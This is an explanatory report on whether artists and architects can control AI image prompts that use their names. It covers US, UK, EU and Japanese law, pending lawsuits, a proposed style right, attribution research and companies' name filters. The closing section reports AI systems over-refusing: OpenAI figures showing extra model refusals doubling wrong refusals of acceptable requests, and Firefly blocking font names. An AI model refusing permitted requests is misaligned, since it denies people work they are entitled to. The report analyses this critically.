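These rulings came at a stage when a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they could plausibly support a claim. Orrick did not find that Stable Diffusion contained the artists' works or that anyone had infringed.

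The model theory relies partly on a remark by Emad Mostaque, then Stability AI's chief executive. He said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could "recreate" any of them. A simple calculation makes this hard to take literally:

2 billion bytes / 5 billion training images = 0.4 bytes per image

That is about three bits, far too little to store a painting. But a model could memorise a few heavily duplicated pictures and retain only general patterns from the rest. The model theory is therefore plausible for some images but weak for most, which may make it harder for artists to sue as one class. Orrick also noted that the complaint did not allege that Stable Diffusion could produce an identical copy of any of the ten artists' works.

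That gap also contributed to the failure of the artists' claim that the companies had illegally removed copyright information, such as signatures and captions. Orrick decided that the law required identical copies and dismissed the claim permanently, though he acknowledged that courts disagreed on this requirement.

The artists came closest to claiming rights over style when they defended their unjust enrichment claim. They argued that Stability AI profited from their reputations and from its product's ability to mimic their styles. Orrick replied that this theory was not in their complaint, which concerned the use of their works, and that federal copyright law overrode the claim as they had written it. He gave them one last chance to revise it. Separate claims against Midjourney concern the use of artists' names.

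The case is still some way from a decision. On 28 September 2026, Orrick extended the timetable at the artists' request, as PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports:

- The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026.
- Expert discovery closes on 12 April 2027.
- Motions for class certification and summary judgment are due on 17 June 2027.
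- Orrick will hear both on 29 September 2027.

Class certification decides whether the ten artists can represent everyone in a similar position. Summary judgment lets a judge decide claims without a trial if the important facts are undisputed. Orrick has not set a trial date, but wrote that he does not expect to allow more delays. Even if the artists won every claim about training, they would not own their styles, though companies could have to pay for the pictures used to train the models.

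### Who is liable when a user types the name?

Typing an artist's name does not infringe copyright, but if the image is substantially similar to a protected work, the user may be liable for copying it, even without knowing that the work existed. Someone who sells the image on T-shirts is in a much worse position than someone who only looks at it, because commercial use is harder to defend as fair use.

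The company may also be liable, either for making the copy itself or for its part in the user's copying. According to PayAuthors' account of the EVOX case, Stability AI argues that users generate the outputs. But when a user types "lighthouse by Rutkowski", the generator determines nearly all of the expression in the picture, including where the rocks go. With a service such as Midjourney, the generator also runs on the company's computers.

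In March 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold companies responsible for their customers' infringement. *Cox v. Sony* concerned an internet provider whose subscribers had shared music illegally. The Court held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement", as Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* explains. The copyright owner must show that the company either encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough, according to Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability*, which also mentions possible consequences for generative AI.

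For named prompts, the ruling helps companies in two ways. First, a general image generator has many lawful uses, so its developer would not be liable merely for knowing that some users type "Greg Rutkowski" and occasionally get a near-copy. Second, a product designed to imitate a style is not necessarily tailored to infringement, because imitating a style is usually lawful. Ogbogu Kalu's model of Hollie Mengert's style was tailored to her work, but if its outputs shared only her colours and brush textures, a claim that it contributed to infringement by users would probably fail. Whether Kalu infringed by copying 32 of her illustrations for training is a separate question.

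*Cox* does not protect a company that promotes copying, and an image generator differs from an internet connection because it makes the picture. Midjourney wants to use *Cox* to narrow a lawsuit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios argue that Midjourney misreads the decision and that *Cox* still allows claims for intentionally promoting infringement (Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*).

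After *Cox*, the inducement claim in *Andersen* may be harder to prove. Orrick allowed it in 2024 because he could infer from the allegations that Stability AI had created Stable Diffusion "to facilitate that infringement by design". If the artists can prove this, their claim may satisfy *Cox*. Mostaque's remark about recreating images is some evidence, but it reads more like a boast about compression than an invitation to copy paintings.

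A company can also face vicarious liability if it has the right and ability to supervise the infringement and benefits from it financially. The Supreme Court considered only contributory liability in *Cox*, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Vicarious liability fits a paid online generator better than a downloaded one. Midjourney can check prompts on its own service, but Stability AI cannot supervise someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home.

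### The UK, the EU and Japan

Other countries also leave style alone unprotected, but they treat training differently.

The main British case is Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI over photographs in Stable Diffusion's training data. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that training took place in the UK. It also dropped its claim about outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*. The High Court therefore never decided whether the training was lawful or whether any generated picture was too close to a Getty photograph.

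The remaining copyright question was whether Stability AI had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by distributing the model there. Getty argued that making the model in the UK would have infringed its copyright (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). On 4 November 2025, the judge accepted that an intangible thing such as a model could count as an "article" under the law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But she ruled that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because it did not store or reproduce Getty's works.

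Getty later got permission to appeal over the meaning of "infringing copy". A High Court judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" (Tobitt, 2025). The appeal went to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, and no judgment appears to have followed yet. If the High Court's ruling stands, a developer can train a model abroad and offer it in Britain with little risk from this kind of claim. A reversal would help photographers and illustrators but would not give them rights over a style.

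EU law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining, including for commercial purposes, if they have lawful access and the owner has not reserved the right. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. That is difficult for an illustrator whose pictures also appear on clients' websites and fan pages. Research organisations have a broader exception, which a Hamburg court applied in 2024 when it rejected a photographer's claim against LAION for downloading his picture to build its dataset.

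A week after the Getty judgment, a Munich court took a different view of what a model contains, ruling in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were copies inside those models. The two cases are not perfectly comparable, because the Munich court had evidence that simple prompts could reproduce the particular lyrics. If a generator reproduces an artist's painting, the artist may have a better claim in Munich than in London, but neither ruling is much help against imitation of style.

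The EU's highest court may soon clarify who is responsible for outputs. One of its advisers has suggested that Google could be liable when its Gemini model gives responses that infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The opinion does not bind the court, but if the judges agree, companies may find it harder to blame only the user who typed the prompt.

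Japan is more permissive about training. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act generally allows people to use works for data analysis and other purposes that do not involve enjoying the works' expression, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. Guidance published by the Agency for Cultural Affairs in 2024 treats style as an idea. But it suggests that the exception may not cover fine-tuning on one creator's works if the aim is to reproduce creative expression that those works share, rather than just their style.

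In Japan, as in the US, an owner has to show both similarity and copying from the earlier work. Under the same guidance, a prompt that names the artist or the work can help to prove that the user knew of the earlier work. If the user had never heard of it but the generator was trained on it, the Agency thinks courts would normally still presume copying. Leaving out the name would therefore be a poor way to avoid liability for a near-copy.

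### Buildings and pictures of buildings

US copyright covers an architect's drawings and, since 1 December 1990, the design of the building itself. The law protects the building's overall form and the arrangement of its spaces and elements, but not standard features such as ordinary windows and doors. Under Copyright Office rules, a "building" is a structure for people to occupy, such as a house, museum or church, so bridges do not count.

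Designs already built by that date did not gain this protection. That excludes all of Frank Lloyd Wright's completed buildings and Le Corbusier's Villa Savoye, which some generators seemed to imitate when Magrill and colleagues asked for an International Style building. Nearly all of Hadid's buildings are recent enough to qualify. The result can differ abroad. Le Corbusier died in 1965, so French copyright in his work lasts until the end of 2035.

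The three examples below all start from a prompt with Hadid's name.

**A new building with Hadid-like curves** is the easiest case. Suppose a user asks for a library by Zaha Hadid and the generator draws a white, flowing building that does not exist. The curves are part of her style, and other architects may use them. To win a copyright claim, Zaha Hadid Architects would have to show that the library copied the form or arrangement of parts of a particular design. In *Zalewski v. Cicero Builder* (2014), a federal appeals court rejected an architect's claim over colonial-style houses because the builders had copied only features he did not own, including conventions of the style. Hadid's forms are far more distinctive than a colonial house, so more of each design would be protected, but copyright still would not give her ownership of curved buildings in general.

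**A recognisable picture of one of Zaha Hadid's buildings**, such as the Heydar Aliyev Center in Baku, probably does not infringe copyright in the US, although a similar picture of a painting normally would. US law lets people make, distribute and display pictures of a completed building if it stands in a public place or is ordinarily visible from one. The rule covers photographs, paintings and "other pictorial representations", which should include generated images, although no court appears to have tested this. It doesn't ban commercial use, so the user could probably sell the picture as a poster.

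The rule removes only the architect's objection, so if the generator had memorised a photograph of the Center and reproduced its viewpoint, light and clouds, the photographer could still object. In *Designworks Homes v. Columbia House of Brokers Realty* (2021), another federal appeals court decided that the rule does not cover floor plans. The Oulu student who asked DALL-E 2 for a Hadid floor plan therefore could not have relied on the rule if the result had matched one of Hadid's plans, though such a match seems very unlikely.

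Many other countries have a similar rule, which lawyers call "freedom of panorama". Its limits vary.

| Country | Pictures of a protected building in public view |
|---|---|
| UK | Allowed, including for commercial use |
| Germany | Allowed for the exterior as seen from public streets and squares, including for commercial use |
| France | Allowed only for individuals and non-commercial use |
| Japan | Allowed for almost any use except constructing a copy |

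Germany's copyright exception for pictures of buildings in public places might not cover generated aerial views, which are a common type of architectural prompt. Germany's highest civil court decided in 2024 that the exception does not cover drone photographs, because the public cannot see that view from the street. In France, a company that put a recognisable Hadid building in an advertisement would need permission whether the picture was photographed or generated.

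Constructing a building that copies Zaha Hadid's design carries the greatest risk. A developer might generate 20 views of the Heydar Aliyev Center, give them to a local architect, and build a museum with the same folds and roofline. This would be copying, just as if the architect had worked from photographs. The US rule that allows pictures of buildings does not allow anyone to use those pictures to construct the same building.

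The local architect would have to design the rooms, structure and services, since the generated views do not supply them. The museum could still infringe, because the law protects a building's overall form as well as its layout. A court would set aside standard features and general ideas, such as a flowing roof, and decide whether too much of the rest of the Center's design had been copied. The developer, the architect and the builder could all be liable, even if the architect did not recognise the Center. After *Cox*, the company behind the generator would probably not be contributorily liable unless it had encouraged people to copy buildings.

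## Does the person named have a right to control, credit or payment?

Artists usually cannot stop someone from typing their name into a private prompt. They have a better chance of stopping a company from advertising with the name, or a seller from putting it on a generated picture. Rights in a name don't depend on copying, so they can apply even if the picture doesn't resemble any particular work.

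### Rights that attach to a name

In the US, an artist can bring a false endorsement claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trade mark statute, when someone uses the artist's name in a way that suggests the artist approved of a product or was connected with it. The artist must have a protectable interest in the name, and the use must be likely to confuse customers. Someone who types Greg Rutkowski's name into a prompt at home has no customers to confuse, but if a shop sells generated pictures of dragons as "the Greg Rutkowski collection", customers could easily think he was involved.

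The right of publicity lets people control commercial uses of their identity. It comes mainly from US state law and differs considerably between states, according to Jenner & Block's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues “Digital Replica” Report*. California's statute covers the knowing use of a person's name on products or in advertising, whether or not it confuses buyers. An advertisement promising "Rutkowski dragons in seconds" could therefore violate the statute even with a disclaimer. The UK has no such general right, so celebrities there have to show that a seller misled the public.

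Newer laws on digital replicas are unlikely to help. Byte Back (2026) reports that eight states have passed them and that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, in June 2026. The bill covers a person's voice and visual likeness, so it would not apply to a generated image of a dragon, even one that closely resembles Rutkowski's work.

A name can also be a trade mark if customers rely on it to identify who supplies particular goods or services. The owner can object to confusing uses, but others can still use the name to refer to the owner, which US law calls nominative fair use. Using a name in the phrase "in the style of" is easier to defend on this ground than using it as the name of a shop or product.

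Moral rights belong to creators personally and can remain with them after they sell the copyright. They include the right to be credited for a work, which doesn't help if the generator has made a new picture that contains none of the artist's work. Artists also have the right not to be credited with something they didn't make, a right that lasts for 20 years after death in the UK. In 1998, the British politician Alan Clark won a case on this ground against the *Evening Standard*, which had published a spoof of his diaries.

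US moral rights are much narrower. The Visual Artists Rights Act covers originals and signed, numbered editions of up to 200 copies, but not posters or advertising. It also excludes anything that copyright doesn't protect. Since US copyright requires a human author, a picture made from a prompt alone probably falls outside the Act. Artists can't easily rely on the Lanham Act instead, because the Supreme Court refused in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003) to read it as creating a general right to credit.

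The table is a rough guide for a living artist with a well-known name.

| Right | Typing the name privately | Advertising the name as a feature | Selling a picture under the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| False endorsement (US) | No | Possible, if customers would infer approval | Strong claim if buyers would think the artist was involved |
| Publicity (some US states) | Very unlikely | Strong claim | Strong claim, subject to free-speech defences |
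| Trade mark | Very unlikely | Possible | Strong claim if the name is a brand for similar goods |
| Credit for one's own work (UK) | No | No | Only if the picture reproduces that work |
| No false credit (UK) | No | Unlikely | Strong claim if the listing presents the artist as the maker |

A listing that calls an AI image "Dragon by Greg Rutkowski" credits him falsely, while "AI dragon in the style of Greg Rutkowski" is accurate and harder to challenge. Ogbogu Kalu's model of Hollie Mengert's style is a less clear case of false credit, because he put her name on the model but didn't claim that she had drawn its pictures.

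### Midjourney's list of artists

The main test of these rights is the part of *Andersen v. Stability AI* that concerns Midjourney. The artists first brought right of publicity claims under California's statute and common law, according to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*. Judge William Orrick dismissed these claims in October 2023 because the artists had not alleged facts showing that any of the companies used their names to sell a product. Dunning and Harris's *Significant Roadblocks for Plaintiffs in Generative Artificial Intelligence Lawsuit* describes the ruling from the winning side, as Dunning represents Midjourney.

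The artists then brought Lanham Act claims and presented evidence that Midjourney had promoted the use of artists' names. In February 2022, Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, posted a link on Discord to a "Midjourney Style List" of more than 4,700 artists' names. The list included Sarah Andersen, Karla Ortiz, Greg Rutkowski, Gerald Brom and Julia Kaye. *Plaintiffs’ Opposition to Defendant Midjourney, Inc.’s Motion to Dismiss* (2024) also cites a "showcase" of users' images made with artists' names and a company magazine that promoted such prompts.

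The artists argued that a reasonably careful art buyer could conclude from this that the people named had sponsored or approved the generator. Midjourney replied that the list was accurate because users could put those names in prompts. The artists answered that the false impression was about their consent, not what the generator could do.

Midjourney also cited another message in which Holz said the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering". Anyone who read it would be unlikely to think the artists had volunteered. Orrick declined to rely on the message so early in the case because the two sides disagreed about what the conversation meant.

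Midjourney's other defences were nominative fair use and freedom of speech. It proposed a free-speech test that lets a creative work use a name relevant to the work, unless the use explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. The artists replied that Midjourney was promoting a product, not expressing anything.

In August 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) allowed the false endorsement claim to proceed. Judge Orrick reasoned that even if the list was not enough by itself, the artists also relied on the showcase, and that whether anyone had been confused could be decided later, on the evidence. He acknowledged *Smith v. Chanel* (1968), in which an appeals court let a perfume seller truthfully name the scent it had copied, but nobody in that case had alleged confusion.

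The list by itself looks like weak evidence. Few people would assume that 4,700 artists had all endorsed one start-up, and a spreadsheet that long looks more like an index than a set of testimonials. The showcase may be more persuasive, because it put individual names beside attractive pictures on the company's own site. But a visitor who understood that users wrote the prompts might not infer anything about the artist. A survey of Midjourney's customers would help more than further argument about what the list implied.

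A false endorsement claim is also separate from a claim about training. A June 2025 order by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the content of the training data as irrelevant to whether false endorsement had occurred. A company that trained only on licensed pictures could therefore still lose a claim over how it advertised artists' names.

The Lanham Act claims were still pending in autumn 2026, according to PayAuthors, but they may not suit a class action. In the *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), the artists estimate that their proposed class has millions of members. The list contained fewer than 5,000 names, so most members could not claim that Midjourney had put them on it.

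### A style as trade dress

The same five artists made a second claim, for trade dress, that comes much closer to ownership of a style. Trade dress is the overall look of a product or its packaging. Trade mark law can protect that look if customers associate it with one source and it isn't functional, meaning that competitors don't need it to make the product work.

The artists argued that each of them has a recognisable combination of features, but some of their descriptions were more specific than others. Andersen's includes a comic about a young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. Rutkowski's is "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style", which would fit many other illustrators.

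Midjourney objected that such descriptions were too broad and would give the artists a monopoly over common ways of drawing. Orrick agreed that nobody owns "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings", but he let the claim proceed because the artists had combined their descriptions with example images, the list, the showcase and an allegation that CLIP works as a "trade dress database".

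That last allegation is misleading about how CLIP works, because CLIP has no separate record of each artist's distinctive features that a user could look up. The artists' lawyers cited Casper and colleagues' study, in which CLIP matched 81% of imitations to the right artist. The study is good evidence that CLIP associates names with looks, but it did not test whether buyers think a generated picture came from the artist.

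Earlier cases mostly favour Midjourney. Courts "have almost uniformly said no" to trade mark protection for an artist's style, according to a leading treatise that Orrick quoted. But in *Romm Art Creations v. Simcha* (1992), a federal judge in New York temporarily blocked posters that imitated Itzchak Tarkay's pictures of women in cafés, and in 2006 a court in Washington state refused to dismiss a claim by the glass artist Dale Chihuly at an early stage. Both claims concerned a recognisable series of products, which is narrower than everything an artist might make. So Andersen probably has a better chance with her striped-shirted character than Rutkowski has with his fantasy scenes.

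Generated pictures can also contain trade marks the user didn't ask for. Stable Diffusion sometimes produced garbled versions of Getty Images' watermark because it had been trained on watermarked photographs. London's High Court found limited trade mark infringement on this basis in November 2025. In California, a federal judge dismissed only one of seven claims in Getty's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Getty Images (US), Inc. v. Stability AI, Ltd. et al*. An artist whose signature appeared on generated pictures might have a similar complaint if the name was still legible.

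### Architects' names as brands

Trade marks may be more useful to famous architects than to most illustrators, because a business often owns the architect's name. The Frank Lloyd Wright Foundation owns trade marks in Wright's name and licenses them for furniture, lighting and other products. US copyright no longer gives it control over the designs of his completed buildings, but a trade mark can last as long as its owner keeps using it.

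Someone who types "frank lloyd wright" to get ideas for an extension is not using the name to sell anything. A company that advertised "Frank Lloyd Wright homes, designed by AI" would obviously invite a legal challenge from the Frank Lloyd Wright Foundation. The description "AI-generated, inspired by Frank Lloyd Wright" would be harder to challenge, although it could still lead to a dispute if it were used to sell a lamp and customers knew that the Foundation licensed lamps.

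Under a 2013 licence, Zaha Hadid's firm had to pay 6% of its income to use her name. The Zaha Hadid Foundation now owns the rights to the name. The firm and the foundation went to court over whether the firm could end the licence, and the firm renamed itself ZHA in June 2026. The licence covered the name the firm traded under, but its staff, like anyone else, could type "zaha hadid" into an image generator without using it as a brand.

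An architect's building can also function as a trade mark, but only if its owner consistently uses it as one. The Rock and Roll Hall of Fame won a ban on a photographer's poster of its Cleveland museum, which I. M. Pei designed. A federal appeals court lifted the ban in 1998 because the museum had not shown that the public saw pictures of the building as identifying who made a product. An invented building in Zaha Hadid's style would be even harder to connect with a trade mark.

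### A proposed right over style

A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026 would give artists much more than these existing rights. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Creative Rights Ensuring Artists’ Technique and Originality are Reserved Act* (2026), or CREATOR Act, went to the House Judiciary Committee. Adobe, which had proposed a similar right to the Copyright Office, is championing the bill, according to Axios' *Bipartisan members introduce new bill to protect creators from AI style theft* (2026). Adobe argues in *The CREATOR Act is the protection artists need* (2026) that existing law protects works, voices and likenesses but fails to protect a visual artist's distinctive look.

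The bill concerns "stylistic impersonation". Under the draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATOR Act* (2026), an AI-generated picture would have to meet both of these conditions:

- Someone intentionally prompted, configured or marketed the system to imitate features that the public associates with an artist.
- The picture combines those features in a way that is likely either to mislead a reasonable viewer about its source or approval, or to affect the market for the artist's work.

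The second part of the second condition is the biggest change. A seller could clearly label a picture as AI-generated, mislead nobody and still be liable for harming the artist's sales. An artist's name in the prompt would be evidence of intent. Leaving it out might make a claim harder to prove, but artists could still rely on other evidence.

Private prompts would remain lawful, because liability would require a sale, public distribution or another commercial use. Adobe describes the bill as a response to commercial impersonation, but the draft defines public distribution to include posting a picture online "whether for sale or otherwise". It might therefore also cover a fan who knowingly shares one for free.

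Developers of general-purpose generators would be liable only if they had intentionally configured the system to imitate a specifically identified artist and had expressly marketed it for that purpose. Midjourney's list might satisfy the marketing requirement, but a generator trained on billions of pictures is not obviously configured to imitate Rutkowski. Liability would be much easier to establish for a commercial model fine-tuned on one illustrator's work and sold under that illustrator's name.

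Damages for wilful violations could reach $150,000 per picture. The right would last for the artist's life plus 10 years, and heirs could renew it for up to 50 years after the artist's death. Wright died in 1959, so his estate could not claim the right whether or not the bill covers architects.

The draft excludes genres, movements and commonly used styles, but courts would have to decide in each case whether a style falls within those exclusions. The law professor James Grimmelmann points out, in a press report reposted by Currier, that some elements of an artist's style are common to a whole genre.

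### Identifying the artist from the picture

A company that runs a generator can easily credit the person named in a prompt because it has the prompt, but everyone else has only the picture. Su and colleagues used their collection of images made with artists' names to test whether software could recover the name from the picture.

The best method identified the right artist from a list of 100 in no more than 91% of images. Prompts with two or three names were the hardest. Training on more prompts helped the software to recognise artists it had already seen, but not new ones. This is a serious problem for a credit system, because users can name anyone.

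Su and colleagues also set the simpler task of telling whether a prompt had named any artist. They used equal numbers of images made with and without artists' names, so guessing would be right half the time. The best accuracy was 92.5% for simple prompts and 70.7% for complex ones.

Those figures would look worse in ordinary use, where most prompts contain no artist's name. In the researchers' Midjourney sample, 25.5% of prompts named an artist. Suppose the software checks 1,000 pictures from complex prompts and is right 70.7% of the time whether or not there was a name:

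- correctly flagged: 255 × 0.707 ≈ 180
- wrongly flagged: 745 × 0.293 ≈ 218

Only about 45% of the flagged pictures would have come from a prompt with an artist's name. At 92.5% accuracy, the figure would be about 81%. That might be good enough to select pictures for a person to check, but not to accuse someone or send a payment automatically.

Even perfect identification would show only that the user typed the name, not how much the artist's work contributed to the picture. Su and colleagues also left out fine-tuned models, which can imitate an artist without a name in the prompt.

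### Tracing a picture to its training data

Data attribution tries to measure that contribution. It looks for the training images that influenced a generated picture, whether or not the user named anyone. One way to define the influence of training image i on picture x is:

influence(i, x) = error on x without i − error on x with i

Here "error" means how badly the model predicts x when it removes noise from a noisy copy of x. The first model learned from every training image except i, and the second from all of them. If leaving out one of Mucha's posters makes the error larger, the poster helped the model produce x.

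Measuring this directly would require training a new model for every image tested, which is impossible with billions of images, so researchers estimate it instead. Su and colleagues tested one such method, called Attribution by Customization. Its developers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on chosen images, so they knew which images had influenced the results and could train software to recognise the connection.

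Data attribution is limited as a basis for credit or payment because it requires knowing what was in the training data, which companies such as OpenAI and Midjourney do not publish. Existing methods also need a lot of computing power. In Su and colleagues' test, attribution methods, which were not built to identify the named artist, were worse at doing so than style descriptors or classifiers trained for the task.

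Repeated images also make influence hard to measure. If the training data contains 200 copies of *The Great Wave*, removing one changes almost nothing, so each copy seems to have had almost no influence, even if the model learned the picture from all 200 together. Researchers can instead remove all of an artist's images at once, but they first have to know which images are the artist's. Even with an influence score, someone would still have to decide what 1% of the influence on a picture is worth, and whether the payment for a photographed building should go to the architect or the photographer.

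### What happened when a company paid artists

Paying artists is much simpler if each one has a separate model. Kapwing, the company that counted names in Midjourney prompts, tried this with a marketplace called Tess, which ran from May 2024 to January 2026. Kapwing's *Learnings from Paying Artists Royalties for AI-Generated Art* is an unusually frank account of the results.

Artists joined by choice and supplied 10 to 20 works in a consistent style, according to Tess. Kapwing fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on each set and let subscribers choose an artist's model. Half of the subscription revenue was for the artists, based on how often customers used each model. If Tess pooled the money, the calculation would be:

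artist's share = 0.5 × revenue × (images made with the artist's model / all images)

With $1,000 of revenue, an artist whose model made 10% of the images would earn $50. Tess could calculate this without identifying styles or tracing training images. But people whose pictures were used to train the original Stable Diffusion model received nothing under this formula.

Kapwing contacted 325 artists, mostly magazine illustrators. Of these, 6.5% agreed to join, 22.4% refused, 20.8% were undecided and the rest did not reply. None of the 11 illustration agencies it approached agreed. With later recruits, about 37 artists took part.

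Some artists who refused to join Tess objected to AI on principle or believed that people should make art by hand. Others worried about devaluing their style, and one did not want a cigarette brand to use it. Artists also feared that colleagues would attack them for joining. Those who did join often wanted passive income or help with repetitive commissions such as gift tags. The muralist Andrew McGuire, who joined, said that Tess let him take part in the discussion about AI instead of being "left on the sidelines", according to Creative Bloq's *Artists are collaborating with a new 'ethical' AI image generator*.

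Tess earned $12,172 in 20 months from 142 customers. Half of that, divided equally among 37 artists, would have come to about $164 each, or roughly $8 a month. Kapwing had already paid $18,000 in advances, so no artist earned anything beyond the advances, and the company lost about $7,000 before counting staff time.

Kapwing blames Tess's failure on poor timing, a lack of focus and unsettled copyright law. A large US media company nearly signed up, but its lawyers stopped the deal. Tess's legal theory was also doubtful. It held that artists owned the copyright in the outputs because the images were in their style, but copyright generally does not protect style.

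The results are too small to prove that artists or customers will always reject such schemes. But Tess had to compete with generators that let users type an artist's name without paying the artist. While these exist, a voluntary scheme will probably struggle unless buyers value the artist's consent or need a licence.

Paying people each time a prompt names them would support them only if the rate were high or the number of prompts were enormous. Kapwing counted 134,695 Midjourney prompts with Rutkowski's name. At one cent per prompt, he would have received about $1,347.

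## Do the limits companies put on names work?

A company that doesn't pay artists for named prompts can still refuse those prompts, or change the generator so that the name has little effect. These limits make it harder to imitate someone by typing their name, but they do much less to stop people from getting the style in other ways.

### What OpenAI and Adobe allow

OpenAI's clearest rule dates from 25 March 2025, when it released the ChatGPT image generator behind the Ghibli wave. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) says the company will refuse requests for images in the style of "a living artist", but doesn't mention dead artists, studios or architects. OpenAI then said it allowed "broader studio styles", The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. At first, ChatGPT applied the rules inconsistently. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but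 allows studio styles*, some requests for Ghibli-style pictures led to a copyright warning and others produced the picture.

It is unclear whether the refusal still applies. OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 (April 2026) and Images 2.5 (September 2026) contain no rule on artists' names. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit attempts to infringe intellectual property, but imitating a style alone usually doesn't infringe it.

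Adobe's generator, Firefly, has blocked names more broadly. In November 2025, tricia_3437 (2025), in *Firefly has lots of work to catch up to current state-of-the-art*, quoted an error message that began "Artist name detected", according to which artists' names did not meet Adobe's guidelines. Adobe's (2026) current guidelines, updated on 15 May, contain no explicit rule on artists' names. They prohibit infringing content, which may include prompts designed to produce it and reference images that contain someone else's copyrighted work.

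Adobe Stock, Adobe's marketplace for images, has the most explicit rule. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters* (2026), updated on 11 June, bars contributors from submitting AI images if the prompt named an artist or used a phrase such as "in the style of". The policy's examples of artists include Banksy, Yayoi Kusama and the architect Frank Gehry. It also bars the names of creative works, including works of architecture. Adobe was already telling contributors about a ban on artists' names in July 2024, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock Getting New Tools to Protect Real Artists From AI-Generated Harm* (2024).

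The table shows what each written rule blocks.

| Rule | Living artists | Dead artists | Studios | Architects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image generator, March 2025 | Yes | No mention | No | No mention |
| OpenAI's usage policies, November 2026 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Adobe's AI guidelines, May 2026 | No mention | No mention | No mention | No mention |
| Adobe Stock, June 2026 | Yes | Yes, with no exception for age | Yes, after "in the style of" | Yes |

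The Adobe Stock rule covers what people can submit for sale, not what they can generate. OpenAI's March 2025 rule may or may not count an architect as an "artist". That question makes little difference for the most popular names, because Zaha Hadid, Frank Lloyd Wright and Antoni Gaudí are all dead.

Google, Midjourney, Stability AI and Black Forest Labs each set their own terms. In *The ultimate guide to Firefly* (2026), Adobe tells users to check the company's terms when they choose a model from Google, OpenAI or Black Forest Labs inside Firefly. In Frochte's 2026 tests, Google's Nano Banana 2 and Black Forest Labs' FLUX 3 both produced pictures from prompts that named Goya, Frans Hals and other long-dead artists, so neither blocked every artist's name. The tests did not include living artists or architects.

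### Filtering the prompt

A prompt filter checks the prompt before the generator makes a picture. The simplest kind searches for names on a list. A more flexible kind uses a language model to interpret the request, so it could recognise a misspelt name or distinguish the sculptor David Smith from other people with the same name.

Companies often use several checks together. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, from October 2023, describes both refusals by ChatGPT and separate software that classified prompts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that first checks the request and a second model that then checks the text, any uploaded pictures and the finished image.

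Filters take less work than retraining, and a company can add a name to one within minutes. Their main drawback is that they refuse acceptable requests. The Firefly user who got the "Artist name detected" message had typed the names of fonts, many of which are named after people.

OpenAI measured this drawback across all its rules for the March 2025 generator. It compared the filters alone with the filters plus ChatGPT's own refusals.

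| Test prompts | Acceptable requests refused, filters only | With ChatGPT's refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people trying to break the rules | 5.9% | 14.4% |
| Written by software for the same purpose | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world use | 0.4% | 0.7% |

In the first test, the extra refusals raised the share of outcomes that followed the rules only slightly, from 95.5% to 97.1%, while wrong refusals more than doubled. Ordinary users, though, would rarely notice a rise in wrong refusals from 0.4% to 0.7%. But these figures combine subjects such as violence and sexual content, and OpenAI gives no separate result for artists' names.

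Checking the finished image can catch violations that the prompt does not reveal. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 reports 685 images that broke the company's rules in tests of the generator's standard mode. The prompt check would have caught 77.2% of them, the image check 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%.

An image check would probably work much less well for style than for nudity. Software can recognise nudity without knowing who made the picture, but recognising an imitation of Greg Rutkowski requires telling his style from those of other fantasy painters. At the accuracy Su and colleagues reported for complex prompts, more than half of the pictures such a check flagged would have come from prompts that named no artist. The check would also block lawful work that happens to resemble someone else's.

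A filter works only on the service that runs it. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs publish models that people can run on their own computers, where neither company sees the prompt, so any limit on names has to be part of the model itself.

### Changing the training pictures or captions

The most direct way for a developer to stop a generator from learning an artist's style is to leave the artist's pictures out of the training data. The developer also avoids copying the pictures without permission.

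Adobe trains Firefly on licensed pictures, mostly from Adobe Stock, and on works whose copyright has expired. It does not collect pictures from the web. Adobe Stock's rule on prompts that name artists may therefore help keep AI imitations of those artists out of Firefly's training data.

Even careful selection of training images may not remove a style completely. If a developer left out every painting by Isaac Levitan but kept Ivan Shishkin's, the generator could still learn to paint similar Russian forests. The dataset may also include pictures by an artist's imitators, students and fans.

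To exclude an artist's work before training, a developer has to find the pictures, including those without a name in the caption, and may end up with a weaker generator. If it waits until after training, it has to train the model again. *HyperErase* (Sun, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes retraining as prohibitively expensive and warns that it can make a model worse in unexpected ways.

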